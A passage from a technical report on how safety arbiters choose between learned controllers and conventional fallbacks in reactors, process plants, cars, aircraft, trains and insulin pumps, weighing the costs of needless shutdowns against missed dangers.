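where $\lambda$ is each channel's rate of false trips, $T$ is the average time to repair one, and $\beta_S$ is the fraction with a shared cause. If each channel trips falsely once in ten years and takes a day to repair, independent failures would cause a needless shutdown about once in 6,000 years. If a tenth of the false trips have a shared cause, the interval falls to about 99 years, and nearly all the shutdowns come from the shared part.

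Engineers need a separate estimate for $\beta_S$ because the causes can differ. A jammed actuator, for example, can keep a valve from closing but won't make it close too early. The formula also leaves out false alarms from working equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of reflected sunlight that a fire detector registers as a flame, and a real flame from welding. Three similar detectors facing the same welder would probably all signal a fire.

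Which rule is cheapest depends on the costs as well as the error rates. Changing from "both must agree" to "either can shut down" removes about $2m$ misses per dangerous hour and adds about $2f$ needless shutdowns per safe hour. It pays if

$$\pi m L > (1-\pi) f C$$

If one hour in 100,000 is dangerous, $L = 1,000$, $C = 1$ and both error rates are 1%, requiring both channels to agree on a shutdown is much cheaper than letting either one trigger it. But at that rate, each channel would trip needlessly about 88 times a year, which no plant would accept. If each channel instead trips needlessly once in ten years, letting either one shut the plant down is cheaper until $C$ reaches about 9.

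A learned controller should therefore be able to trigger a shutdown on its own only if its false alarms are rare enough for the process concerned. Giving it one of three votes, alongside two conventional channels, limits the harm from its false alarms but also lets it block some shutdowns. If one conventional channel has failed, the learned controller's vote to carry on is enough to block a shutdown that the other channel has correctly requested.

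### How often reactors trip needlessly

US nuclear plants have to report every unplanned reactor trip, so they have some of the best public data on shutdowns. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) counts 34 "general transients" in 2022, over about 86 reactor-years of operation. These are trips whose cause did not directly affect the systems that remove heat after a shutdown. The rate was about 0.4 per reactor-year, compared with an average of almost one since 1988. Because the category includes turbine trips and shutdowns by operators as well as false trips, needless trips must be rarer than this, but the paper doesn't give a separate rate for them.

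*Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, by Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), gives a lower limit on how often protection systems trip reactors needlessly. US reactors tripped 383 times between January 2007 and July 2012, and the researchers selected 96 trips that a better system or procedure might have prevented. Of these, 16 began in the reactor protection system, through component failures, human errors, faulty procedures or a design flaw. Johnson and Ma's figures for operating time put that at one needless trip from the protection system in about 32 reactor-years. The true rate could be higher because the other 287 trips may include needless ones from the protection system that did not meet the selection criteria.

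Most of the 16 trips happened during maintenance or testing. In eight, a component had failed and a test then put another channel into its tripped condition. If a reactor trips when two channels signal danger, testing one this way means that a single false signal from another will shut the reactor down. Quinn and colleagues suggest testing less often, where a risk analysis supports it. But tests also find faults that would keep a channel from detecting a real danger, so testing less often could reduce needless trips but also make the reactor more likely not to trip when it should.

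Ordinary control systems caused more of the 96 trips than protection systems did. Feedwater control systems, which regulate the water supply to the steam generators or reactor, caused 26 trips, 22 of them through failed electronic components. A learned controller that did this job better could prevent shutdowns without any authority over the protection system.

Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, attribute 19 unexpected US reactor trips from 2016 to 2023 to digital failures, about 5.6% of all such trips. They also found 43 safety-significant digital events in those years, 20 of them related to software. The records don't consistently include how many devices were in use or for how long, so engineers can't turn these counts into failure rates. Anyone comparing a learned controller with conventional software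 will have the same problem.

### What a needless shutdown costs

Quinn and colleagues put the downtime after a reactor trip at about two days. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a count by the trade website NukeWorker, gives an average of about 11 days to return to 95% power. The longer figure covers all kinds of trip, including those that presumably needed repairs, and it measures the time to reach nearly full power rather than the time to return to service. Two days may be closer to the downtime from a false alarm that needs no repairs.

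A shutdown is expensive because a nuclear plant costs almost as much to own when shut down as when running. NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, adds that the owner may have to buy replacement electricity to meet its contracts, usually at a higher price. NRC's *Replacement Energy Cost Estimates for Nuclear Power Plants* estimates this cost by comparing simulations of the regional power supply with and without the plant.

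*Costs of "conservative" action*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, criticises a precautionary shutdown of two reactors at Palo Verde in Arizona and puts its cost at roughly $6 million a day. If that figure covers both reactors, needlessly tripping one would cost about $6 million for a two-day shutdown and $33 million for an 11-day one. If a severe accident would cost $100 billion, a number invented for illustration, the break-even probability of an accident would be about one in 17,000 for the shorter shutdown and one in 3,000 for the longer. At these costs, shutting down is justified even by very weak evidence of a severe accident.

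In the process industry, costs vary much more. Risknowlogy's *The Spurious Trip Level™ Concept For Safety Functions*, a consultancy's rating scheme, has levels for needless trips costing from €100,000 to over €20 million each. For most of the scale, each higher level also requires the probability of a needless trip to be ten times lower. Between the bottom of level 1 and the bottom of level 5, costs rise by a factor of about 100, while the permitted probability falls by a factor of 10,000. A company following the scheme would therefore accept a smaller average loss from expensive trips than from cheap ones. Kenexis, another consultancy, proposes a simpler rule, which is to add enough redundancy that a single false signal can't shut the plant down if the shutdown would cost more than about $500,000. Both are design aids and don't measure what shutdowns have cost.

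### Should rare catastrophes count the same as small costs?

One objection to this arithmetic is that it treats a catastrophe as equivalent to many small losses. A company can survive a thousand needless stops but perhaps not one explosion, and a favourable average over many decades doesn't help if the explosion comes in the first. The harm also falls on different people. Needless stops cost the owner money, while an accident may kill workers and neighbours. The probability of a rare accident is also the hardest number in the calculation to estimate, and if the owner's engineers put it ten times too low, the arithmetic may justify the wrong decision.

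The designer can allow for some of this by giving accidents extra weight. British safety law does so in effect, since a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If $w$ is the extra weight, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C}{C + wL}$$

With $w = 10$, $L = 1,000$ and $C = 50$, the break-even probability of danger falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%. The rare-danger monitor would then be worth having as long as $C$ stayed below about 100, instead of 10.

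Needless interventions can also kill, so the stronger objection that no amount of money saved could justify a death is not decisive. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that goes off while someone is driving. They also point out that even an uneventful shutdown stresses equipment, and that the risk of an accident can be higher when the plant restarts.

Even someone who refuses to put a price on life has to compare the deaths a safety system causes with the deaths it prevents. Suppose a car's monitor brakes needlessly 100 times for every real danger it catches, and each real danger would have caused 0.1 deaths on average. If one needless stop in 10,000 causes a death, the monitor causes 0.01 deaths for every 0.1 it prevents. If one in 500 causes a death, the monitor causes 0.2 deaths for every 0.1 it prevents.

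The objection is much harder to answer for equipment that can stop safely. If one needless reactor shutdown in a million led to a severe accident, 100 needless shutdowns for each accident prevented would add only 0.0001 accidents. Nearly all of $C$ would then be money, and a regulator can reasonably require the owner to spend a lot of it. For a car in traffic or an aircraft in flight, $C$ includes a substantial risk to life, so giving extra weight only to missed interventions could kill people.

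### When people disable the system

Plant operators, like F-16 pilots, may switch off a safety function that intervenes too often. The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?* warns that frequent needless trips undermine operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the function, temporarily or permanently. Adelard similarly expects that operators may come to ignore an AI sensor with many false positives, even when an alarm is genuine. In the rare-danger example, ignoring an alarm would be right about 100 times in 101, so operators would learn from experience to ignore the genuine ones too.

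These are professional warnings rather than measurements, but there are real cases. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, its chief electronics technician testified that the general alarm was set not to sound automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake the crew. Transocean, the rig's owner, defended the setting as accepted practice.

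Developers can also weaken a safeguard before anyone uses it. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its driving software was designed to wait one second after detecting an emergency before it could brake hard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. The software registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the delay used up most of the remaining time.

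Neither case shows how many false alarms people will tolerate, which may be far fewer than the calculation allows. Suppose dangerous over-pressure occurs in the reaction vessel once in ten years, with $L = 1,000$ and $C = 1$. By that calculation, the pressure switch would be worth having even if it stopped the process needlessly 1,000 times a decade, or about twice a week. Operators would surely start bypassing it well before needless stops became that frequent. If they bypassed it only a tenth of the time, the average loss from missed dangers would be 100 units a decade, as much as from 100 needless stops.

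According to The Petro Solutions, IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum rate of needless trips for each safety function. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the standard gives no guidance on how to use the estimated rate in choosing a design. For the vessel, the sensible maximum is the highest rate the operators will tolerate, even though many more stops would be acceptable on cost alone.

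## How can the conservative choice be made less harmful?

To keep operators from bypassing a safety function, a designer can make needless interventions rarer or less harmful. That usually means giving the arbiter an alternative to a full stop, or specifying when it should not act. Each remedy also allows some failure that a plain stop would have prevented.

### Slowing down before stopping

A *graded response* restricts the equipment in steps. It may first cap the speed, then slow the equipment down, and stop it only if the danger remains. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) write in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that the fallback in a Simplex system often just halts the equipment. For their test rover, they used a safety envelope, which can limit the rover's speed and how close it may come to obstacles.

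In the earlier case, a missed intervention causes a loss of 1,000 units and a needless stop causes a loss of 50, so the arbiter should stop the equipment when the probability of danger is above 4.8%. Suppose the arbiter can also slow the equipment, which causes a loss of 2 units if there is no danger and prevents 80% of accidents if there is. Slowing down then has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between about 0.25% and 19%, and stopping has the lowest above that. The arbiter therefore responds to much weaker evidence than before, but needs stronger evidence to stop.

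This allows a new kind of missed intervention. At a 10% probability of danger, the new arbiter slows the equipment when the old one would have stopped it, and a fifth of the accidents still happen. If slowing prevents 80% of accidents, its average loss is about 22 units, compared with 45 for stopping. If it prevents only half, its average loss rises to about 52 units, and the arbiter should have stopped the equipment.

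Graded responses are especially useful when many units follow the same rule. The frequency of Europe's power grid is normally 50 Hz and rises when generation exceeds demand. Germany's older rules required small solar installations to disconnect at 50.2 Hz. As solar power grew, a modest rise in frequency could have removed far more generation at once than the 3,000 MW loss that the European grid keeps reserves to cover. Newer rules require each installation to reduce its output by 40% for every hertz above 50.2 Hz, so at 50.4 Hz it cuts its output by 8% instead of disconnecting. However, the installation also stays connected for longer if the local network has separated from the main grid, so it needs another way to detect the separation.

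### A taxiing aircraft that can slow down

Collins Aerospace, a US avionics company, applied a graded response to a learned system that steers an aircraft along runways and taxiways. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline. According to *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), the aircraft must stay on the pavement, and it should make as few unnecessary stops on the runway as possible because another aircraft may be about to land there.

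The arbiter can send "normal", "slow" or "halt", depending on how far the aircraft is from the centreline and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. Suppose an aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s is pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 50 m to stop and drifts 4.4 m sideways while stopping. At 5 m/s, it needs 12.5 m and drifts 1.1 m.

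To make these decisions, the arbiter needs its own estimate of the aircraft's position. Conventional monitors provide it, and the arbiter uses whichever has the most confidence in its estimate:

- The preferred monitor adds up velocity readings from GPS.
- If GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, a conventional vision program finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns.
- If neither is available, an inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings, starting from the best earlier estimate.

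Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. The arbiter uses it to decide when to lift a temporary "slow" or "halt". The extra monitors reduce stops because, for example, the arbiter still has a position when it loses GPS.

The researchers deliberately used poorly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both tests the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These results show that the arbiter can catch a bad network, but not that it reduces stopping, because Cofer gives no count of stops and no comparison with an arbiter that can only halt.

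The design can also fail in new ways. The vision program periodically corrects the GPS monitor's position, so an error in one can spread to the other. Slowing down can also make the inertial monitor less accurate, because its errors grow with time. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration makes the position estimate wrong by 2 m after 20 seconds and by 8 m after 40 seconds. An aircraft that halves its speed takes twice as long to cover the same distance, so this error quadruples.

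### More than one fallback

Another remedy is to give the arbiter several fallbacks. *The Safety Shell* (2023) reviews designs for automated cars in which a single simplified safety channel checks the main one. Some of these designs react to false alarms and can do little once they have taken over.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) ranks the fallbacks so that the car makes an emergency stop only as a last resort. If the main planner's output fails a check, the car first tries to continue its last planned manoeuvre, which may be enough if the fault is brief. It can also follow a fail-safe path. In simulated driving, the car avoided collisions even when one component gave unsafe commands. However, the emergency stop is the only unchecked action, and the car takes it in the least-tested situation. Leaving it unchecked is unavoidable, because the car has to do something when every plan has failed.

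*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies the same idea to perception. When the car's learned perception fails, the system first switches to other learned models, and only then to a path without AI. Trying another learned model first preserves more of the car's abilities, but an unfamiliar scene may make all the learned models fail in the same way, in which case the time spent switching is wasted.

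A fallback that can plan a route is more useful than one that can only brake. *SafetyNet* (2021) added a fallback layer to a learned driving planner and compared the planner with and without it in simulation. The fallback reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. But passive driving rose by 29.5%, so the fallback may have replaced some of the harm from hard braking with delays for other traffic.

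BMW makes its fallback less sensitive to false alarms. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), its Personal Pilot L3 system checks safety constraints separately for each type of sensor and switches to a fallback path if the car violates two or more. A false radar reading alone therefore can't trigger the switch, but neither can a real obstacle that only one type of sensor detects. A separate "comfort" channel that combines all the sensors may slow the car for such an obstacle, but if that channel fails, the fallback gives no protection.

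### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye argues that "safer" does not always mean "better" in driving decisions. The safest way to drive down a residential street with parked cars on both sides is to crawl in case a child runs out, but a car that did this would block traffic. Hard braking can also be unsafe, for example on a busy motorway.

A majority vote among three systems can settle whether to brake, because at least two of them must agree, but steering has more than two options. If one system plans to pass an obstacle on the left, another on the right, and the third plans to stop, there is no majority. Averaging the two steering commands could drive the car into the obstacle.

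Mobileye's answer, described in the independent technical summary *Mobileye Perception Stack* (2026), is a design with a *primary* system, a *guardian* and a *fallback*. The primary proposes a path, and the guardian checks whether it is safe. If the guardian accepts the path, the car follows it; otherwise, the car follows the fallback's path. The guardian never has to compare two paths or produce one of its own.

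| Primary's path | Guardian's decision | Path the car follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Accepts it | Primary's | Safe, whatever the fallback planned |
| Safe | Wrongly rejects it | Fallback's | Safe if the fallback's path is safe |
| Unsafe | Rejects it | Fallback's | Safe if the fallback's path is safe |
| Unsafe | Wrongly accepts it | Primary's | Unsafe |

No single mistake produces an unsafe result. This is the basis for the claim in Mobileye's annual report for 2024 that the system fails only if two subsystems fail at once. If the three fail independently with small probabilities $p_P$, $p_G$ and $p_F$, the probability of an unsafe result is about

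$$p_P\,p_G + p_P\,p_F + p_G\,p_F$$

If each of the three fails independently in one situation in a thousand, the car is unsafe in about three in a million, the same as with two-of-three voting. But if a shared cause also makes all three fail together in one situation in 10,000, the total rises to about 103 in a million, as it would with voting.

The independence of the three parts therefore matters more than the rule. Mobileye bases one perception subsystem on cameras and another on radar and lidar, and says the chance that both miss an object is the product of their separate chances. Using different sensors removes some shared causes of failure, such as glare, but not errors in a shared map, like the mislabelled lane edge that contributed to the Cruise car's decision to move off, or objects that are hard for any sensor to detect. According to *Mobileye Perception Stack*, the primary uses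 the camera subsystem and the guardian uses both. If so, a camera fault could cause an unsafe path and also mislead the guardian that checks it.

Redundancy also works better against some errors than others. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report of a 2025 talk by Amnon Shashua, describes Mobileye's design as a remedy for rare, unpredictable errors. The talk separated these from errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track, whose cause they need to find and remove.

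It is also unclear how well the design avoids needless braking. *Mobileye Perception Stack* reports that the car acts on a hazard if either perception subsystem detects it. A false detection by one subsystem could therefore still make the car brake. At the end of 2024, Mobileye still listed both self-driving products that would use the design as future deployments, so its claims rested on engineering arguments rather than a record on the road.

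Porsche describes a similar arrangement in which the supervisor checks both the main path and the fallback path and selects the safer one. In its example, a pallet falls off a lorry and blocks the lane, and the fallback has already calculated a quick way to a safe position. Comparing two paths is harder than judging one, as Mobileye's guardian does. But Porsche's supervisor could avoid an unsafe fallback path that the car would follow under Mobileye's rule once the guardian rejected the main path.

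### Making generators wait

Some rules forbid a protective action until a disturbance has lasted for a certain time. When lightning strikes a power line, the voltage nearby may fall almost to zero until circuit breakers isolate the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. If generators disconnected at once to protect themselves, the grid would lose their power because of a problem that was about to end.

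*Ride-through* rules prevent this. EU Regulation 2016/631 requires new large generators to stay connected if the voltage at their connection point briefly falls to zero. Grid operators set how long generators must do this, between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds. A generator may still disconnect if its own equipment has an electrical fault.

A delay helps only if it is longer than most harmless disturbances and shorter than the time it takes for damage to occur:

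$$t_{harmless} < T < t_{damage}$$

For some equipment, no delay satisfies both conditions. For example, Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking left its test car almost no time to brake.

A delay can help, as it did on California's grid. In August 2016, a wildfire caused a fault on a power line, and about 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped. About 700 MW of it disconnected because the inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, calculated a false low frequency from the briefly distorted voltage. Engineers then added a delay before the inverters disconnect, so that a false reading lasting a fraction of a second no longer disconnects them.

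The new risk is that a generator that has to wait may break down if a disturbance doesn't end as expected, and the grid could then lose it for months instead of minutes. Ride-through rules also protect the grid only against the disturbances they were written for. On 400 kV networks in continental Europe, the same EU regulation requires new large generators to tolerate 420 to 440 kV for at least 20 minutes, but it sets no such requirement above 440 kV. A rule for brief voltage dips does not help in a cascade driven by rising voltage, like the Iberian blackout.

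### Keeping a train moving in a tunnel

Stopping is usually the safe response to an emergency on a train, but not if the train is on fire in a tunnel. Smoke collects there, passengers have few ways out, and firefighters may take a long time to reach them. Modern European trains therefore let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake. When a passenger pulls the handle, the brakes apply automatically unless the driver acknowledges the alarm within about ten seconds. The driver can't override the brake while the train is leaving a platform, because a passenger may be caught in a door and it is better to stop at once.

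This rule makes the safe state depend on location, and still stops the train if the driver is incapacitated. It requires a train that can keep moving, so EU rules require that passenger trains can run at 80 km/h with a fire on board for at least 4 minutes, or 15 minutes if they use long tunnels. At that speed a train covers 20 km in 15 minutes, which is enough to get out of most tunnels or reach a place where firefighters can work.

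An override of the passenger's handle can't help if the train stops for another reason. In November 2000, a funicular train caught fire in a tunnel at Kaprun, Austria. The fire damaged the hydraulic system, and the loss of pressure automatically applied the brakes, as the designers intended. The train stopped in the tunnel, and 155 people died. To prevent the stop, the designers would have had to change how the brakes responded to a loss of pressure, and that change could cause a different accident on a steep slope.

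The driver may also keep a train moving when it ought to stop. In 1998, near Eschede in Germany, a passenger on a high-speed train told a conductor that a piece of metal had come through the floor. The conductor wanted to inspect the damage before stopping the train, and it derailed before he could pull the brake, killing 101 people. The accident didn't involve a tunnel or an override, but it shows the danger of checking an alarm before acting on it, since a train at 200 km/h travels more than 500 m in ten seconds.

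### Insulin pumps that stop and start again

Switching off an insulin pump is safe only for a limited time. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose until the person loses consciousness. If the person gets too little for several hours, acids called ketones build up in the blood, which can also be fatal. Pump users usually have no long-acting insulin in reserve in their bodies. Switching off the pump, the only fallback in Phan and colleagues' simulation, therefore protects only against the effects of too much insulin.

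Commercial insulin pumps limit how long they stay off. An early Medtronic design stopped delivery for up to two hours when a glucose sensor reached a preset low value. If the user didn't respond, it then resumed the basal supply (the small, continuous dose) for four hours before it could stop again, so it was off for at most a third of the time. Sensors can give falsely low readings, for example when someone sleeps on one, and the timer limits the resulting harm even if the pump doesn't detect the error.

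The ASPIRE In-Home trial, published in 2013, compared this kind of pump with a similar one that had a sensor but did not suspend delivery. It lasted three months and included 247 people with type 1 diabetes who were prone to low glucose at night. With automatic suspension, low-glucose episodes at night were about 32% less frequent, and a combined measure of their depth and length was about 38% lower. Average glucose, measured by a standard blood test, was no worse. Nobody developed the dangerous build-up of acids. Four people had severe low glucose, all in the group without suspension. If suspension made no difference, all four would be in that group by chance about one time in 15, so the trial is much better evidence about ordinary episodes than severe ones.

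Stopping insulin delivery when glucose reaches a low threshold is rather late, because insulin already in the body keeps working for hours. Some newer pumps stop delivery when they predict low glucose. Tandem's Basal-IQ stops it if it predicts a value below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes, and restarts it when glucose begins to rise. Delivery can be off for no more than two hours in any two and a half. In a trial with 103 people, published in 2018, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 2.6% of the time with this feature and 3.2% without it, a difference of about nine minutes a day.

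Suspending insulin earlier leads to more needless suspensions, so it helps to know how much harm they do. Sherr and colleagues tested this in 2014 by stopping basal insulin for two hours on randomly chosen nights when glucose was not low. Glucose rose, but ketones did not reach dangerous levels. This is unusually direct evidence about how much harm a needless intervention does, which engineers in most industries have to estimate.

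The time limit can also cause harm. If glucose is still low after two hours and the person is unconscious, the pump resumes insulin delivery and may make things worse. An alarm can wake the user or a relative, but the arbiter then depends on somebody hearing it.

### Does the added complexity defeat the purpose?

The main objection to all these remedies is that they make the arbiter more complex. Designers let a conventional system overrule a learned one largely because the conventional system is simple enough to check, and every extra fallback, timer or exception makes it harder to check.

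In Sha's model of software failure, if exceptions doubled the complexity of the simple program in the earlier example and the development effort stayed the same, the program would fail in about 9.5% of missions instead of 5%, no better than the single complex program. Exceptions also make testing harder. Ten exceptions that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. Adding a timer makes the response depend on earlier events, and the NRC's guidance on priority modules then calls for tests of every possible sequence.

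There is evidence for the objection. On Qantas flight 72, the design flaw was in the method for rejecting brief false readings, which was meant to prevent needless reactions. *SafetyNet* describes a problem in its own software that appeared only when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed while the car was close to the line dividing the traffic. Cofer asks whether monitors and a backup can be easier to verify than the learned component. *Savvy* (2024) calls the logic for taking control complex, because it has to trade safety against performance.

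Hobbs and colleagues say that a safety mechanism is generally easier to verify than the main controller because it can ignore performance. But most of the remedies give up part of that advantage. For example, one requirement for the taxiing aircraft, "Minimise unnecessary stopping", is partly a performance goal, so engineers have to verify that the arbiter meets it without missing real dangers.

Formal methods can handle part of the added complexity. Collins generated the logic that selects monitors and commands from a formal specification, along with a proof that the logic was correct. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examined a BMW design that has two driving channels, one normal mode and three fallback modes. If the driver doesn't take over in time, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre such as slowing down. Software can exhaustively check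 the switching between a few modes, which it can't do for a large neural network. Such a check can show that the car always enters the specified mode, but not that slowing down is the right response on a particular stretch of road.

Designers can also keep complexity out of the last layer of protection. In the pressure vessel, software might reduce the feed at 8 bar and stop it at 9 bar, while the hardwired switch still acts at 10 bar. The software could contain dozens of exceptions without changing how the switch works. This narrows the operating range, since the process has to stay below 8 bar to avoid any intervention.

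*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proposes a less strict approach for cars. A verified program detects obstacles with lidar and can override the learned driving system. It uses learned lane detection to judge how much an obstacle matters, so that it doesn't have to brake for everything nearby. It excludes the learned system's other perception results because they would invalidate the safety guarantee. If all the learned system's inputs fail together, the overall risk is slightly higher than it would be without the lane information. The researchers accept this in return for less cautious driving.

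Keeping the last layer simple works for the vessel because its final action, closing the feed, does little harm, but it works less well when the final action is dangerous. A train's brake has to respond differently in a tunnel, and an insulin pump has to start again after a while, so the last layer must include these exceptions.

Whether an exception is worth adding depends on what needless stops and accidents cost. In the earlier example, the vessel's drifting pressure switch trips needlessly ten times for every justified trip. Suppose an exception would prevent all ten needless trips. If a needless stop costs 1 unit and an accident costs 1,000, the exception saves 10 units, so it is worth adding only if the chance that it blocks the one justified trip is below 1%. That chance includes any bugs the exception introduces. Supporting the claim that it is below 1% takes about 300 realistic tests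 without a failure. If an accident costs 100,000 units, the limit falls to 0.01% and the number of tests rises to about 30,000. Replacing the switch would be easier. But if a needless stop costs 50 units and an accident costs 1,000, the same exception is worth adding even if it blocks the justified trip almost half the time.

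## Could a learned controller or a person have the last word?

All the remedies so far leave the final decision with conventional logic. A designer could instead give it to the learned controller, to a second trained model that chooses between the two, or to a person.

### The case for the learned controller

The best argument for giving the learned controller the last word is that it may have information the conventional system lacks. If the vessel's pressure switch has drifted, for example, a controller trained on years of batches could recognise a false alarm from the temperature and flow readings. In the earlier example, ten of every eleven trips were needless, so there is plenty to gain from overruling false alarms.

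However, better conventional logic could often do the same job. Engineers could add a second pressure sensor, or a written rule that compares pressure with temperature. On Qantas flight 72, taking the middle of three readings would have been enough. The case for a learned controller is therefore strongest where nobody can write a rule for recognizing false alarms.

The learned controller may also perform better overall. Adelard's examples are reducing temperature swings while a plant changes its output, and planning a robot's movements to limit stress on its parts. But Adelard thinks an AI system is unlikely to beat the existing solution on every input. A controller that performs better on average can still do worse in the rare cases where a shutdown is needed.

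Sometimes the fallback is less capable than the learned controller. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but can rule out safe uses of the untrusted controller. Suppose a load falls off a lorry 30 m in front of a car doing 20 m/s. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 33.3 m to stop, so the car would hit the load at about 6 m/s. A learned controller that steered into an empty lane would miss it. An arbiter that always chose the fallback would cause this collision, although it could confirm that the lane was empty only by relying on some sensor or program.

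### Adding, delaying and cancelling a shutdown

A learned controller that can add shutdowns can cause needless ones, and one that can cancel them can cause accidents. Between these is permission to *delay* a shutdown for a limited time. Let $t_{damage}$ be the time from the trip to the first damage if nobody acts, and $t_{stop}$ the time a shutdown takes to work. The longest safe delay is then

$$D = t_{damage} - t_{stop}$$

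Suppose the pressure switch opens at 10 bar, the vessel is safe up to 14 bar, and a shutdown takes two minutes to stop the pressure rising. At 0.5 bar a minute, the pressure takes eight minutes to reach 14 bar, so a delay of up to six minutes is safe, but at 2 bar a minute it takes only two minutes, so no delay is safe. Runaway reactions accelerate, so designers would have to base the maximum delay on the fastest rise they consider credible.

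A hardwired timer could enforce the limit, provided that the learned controller can't restart it. A series of delays would amount to a cancellation.

| Permission | Result of a mistake by the learned controller | What engineers need evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Add a shutdown | A needless shutdown | How often the controller raises false alarms |
| Delay a shutdown, up to a fixed limit | A later shutdown, but still in time if the limit is right | How fast the danger can develop |
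| Cancel a shutdown | An accident | How often the controller cancels a shutdown that was needed |

Whether a limited delay is safe depends on the vessel and the timer, which engineers can analyse, not on the learned controller. But a delay prevents a needless shutdown only if the false reading clears by itself or somebody uses the time to check it. If the switch has drifted and nobody checks the reading, the plant will still stop a few minutes later.

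### Blending two steering commands

*Weighted Simplex* avoids choosing between the controllers by mixing their commands. If $\theta_L$ is the learned controller's steering command and $\theta_C$ the conventional controller's, the vehicle steers at

$$\theta = W_L\,\theta_L + W_C\,\theta_C, \qquad W_L + W_C = 1$$

Ordinary Simplex allows only weights of 0 and 1, so control can change abruptly. In a pacemaker, for example, a jump from 65 to 120 beats a minute could make the patient dizzy.

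Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, using a one-tenth-scale car on an indoor track. The learned controller was a neural network trained on 6,000 camera images. The conventional controller used lane markings in the same camera's images to steer 30 degrees left, straight ahead or 30 degrees right. It identified the type of track correctly in 89.6% of 3,000 test images and became unreliable above 0.35 m/s, so the car had no verified fallback.

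The arbiter learned the weights by trial and error, and could also change the car's speed. At each step it earned a reward of

$$r = v\,(1 - t)$$

where $v$ is the speed and $t$ is 0 if the lane program detects both markings, 0.5 if it detects one and 10 if it detects neither. Driving faster therefore earned more, but leaving the track cost nine times the current speed. After training, the arbiter gave the network about 95% of the weight on straight sections and 80% in curves.

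The researchers ran each controller for ten laps. At 0.65 m/s, the conventional controller left the track ten times in the curves, and the network eight times. With the learned weights, the car left the track three times. Overall, this learned blend left the track 60% less often than the network alone. *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots*, an earlier account of the work by Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues, reports a 40% reduction for a fixed blend. The fixed blend gave the network 80% of the weight whenever the two commands differed by more than a set amount, and otherwise followed the network. It also slowed the car when the controllers disagreed.

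These results are weaker evidence for a learned arbiter than they first appear:

- The published comparisons are with each controller driving alone. They don't include an ordinary Simplex switch, so they can't show that blending is better than switching.
- The arbiter learned its weights on the same track that the researchers used for the comparison.
- In the earlier account, the single controllers drove at constant speeds, but the blends varied their speed and the researchers sorted the track exits by speed afterwards. A blend that spent less time at 0.65 m/s would have had fewer chances to leave the track at that speed.
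- The lane program supplied one of the two commands and also determined the reward, so an error in it could affect both.

The arbiter also made mistakes in situations that were not in its training, and the model car occasionally left the track until the researchers trained the arbiter for longer. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate some violations of their limits. That excludes systems such as pressure vessels, where a violation can cause a burst.

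### Why a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe

Suppose a car 2 m wide approaches an obstacle of the same width. To avoid it, the centre of the car must pass at least 2 m from the centre of the obstacle. The learned controller steers to pass 2.5 m to the left, and the conventional controller steers to pass 2.5 m to the right. Either command is safe. If the car's sideways movement is proportional to its steering command, a blend passes the centre of the obstacle at a distance of

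$$2.5\,|2W_L - 1| \text{ metres}$$

The car hits the obstacle whenever the learned controller has between 10% and 90% of the weight. With the fixed blend of 80% and 20%, the car would come within 1.5 m of the centre, so it would hit. With a blend of 95% and 5%, it would pass at 2.25 m and miss.

Braking commands don't have this problem. If any braking of at least 4 m/s² avoids a collision, then a blend of 4 and 6 m/s² avoids it too. Mathematicians call a set *convex* if everything between any two of its members also belongs to it. The safe braking commands form a convex set, but the safe steering commands don't, because there is a gap in the middle.

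Blending can also weaken a safe command by mixing it with an unsafe one. If the fallback brakes at 6 m/s² and the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s², a blend that gives the learned controller 80% of the weight accelerates at 0.4 m/s². The blend that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A limits this risk by giving the backup full control once the safety margin reaches zero.

One remedy is to check the blended command itself before sending it. Another is to choose one controller and keep to it until the car is past the obstacle. If an arbiter switched between left and right every tenth of a second, the car would go roughly straight ahead, as it would with an equal blend.

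### Learning when to switch

A learned arbiter can also choose one controller outright. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) trained such an arbiter to decide when a simulated six-rotor drone should cut its thrust and open a parachute. The parachute keeps the drone from leaving its permitted area but ends the mission, so the arbiter can switch only once.

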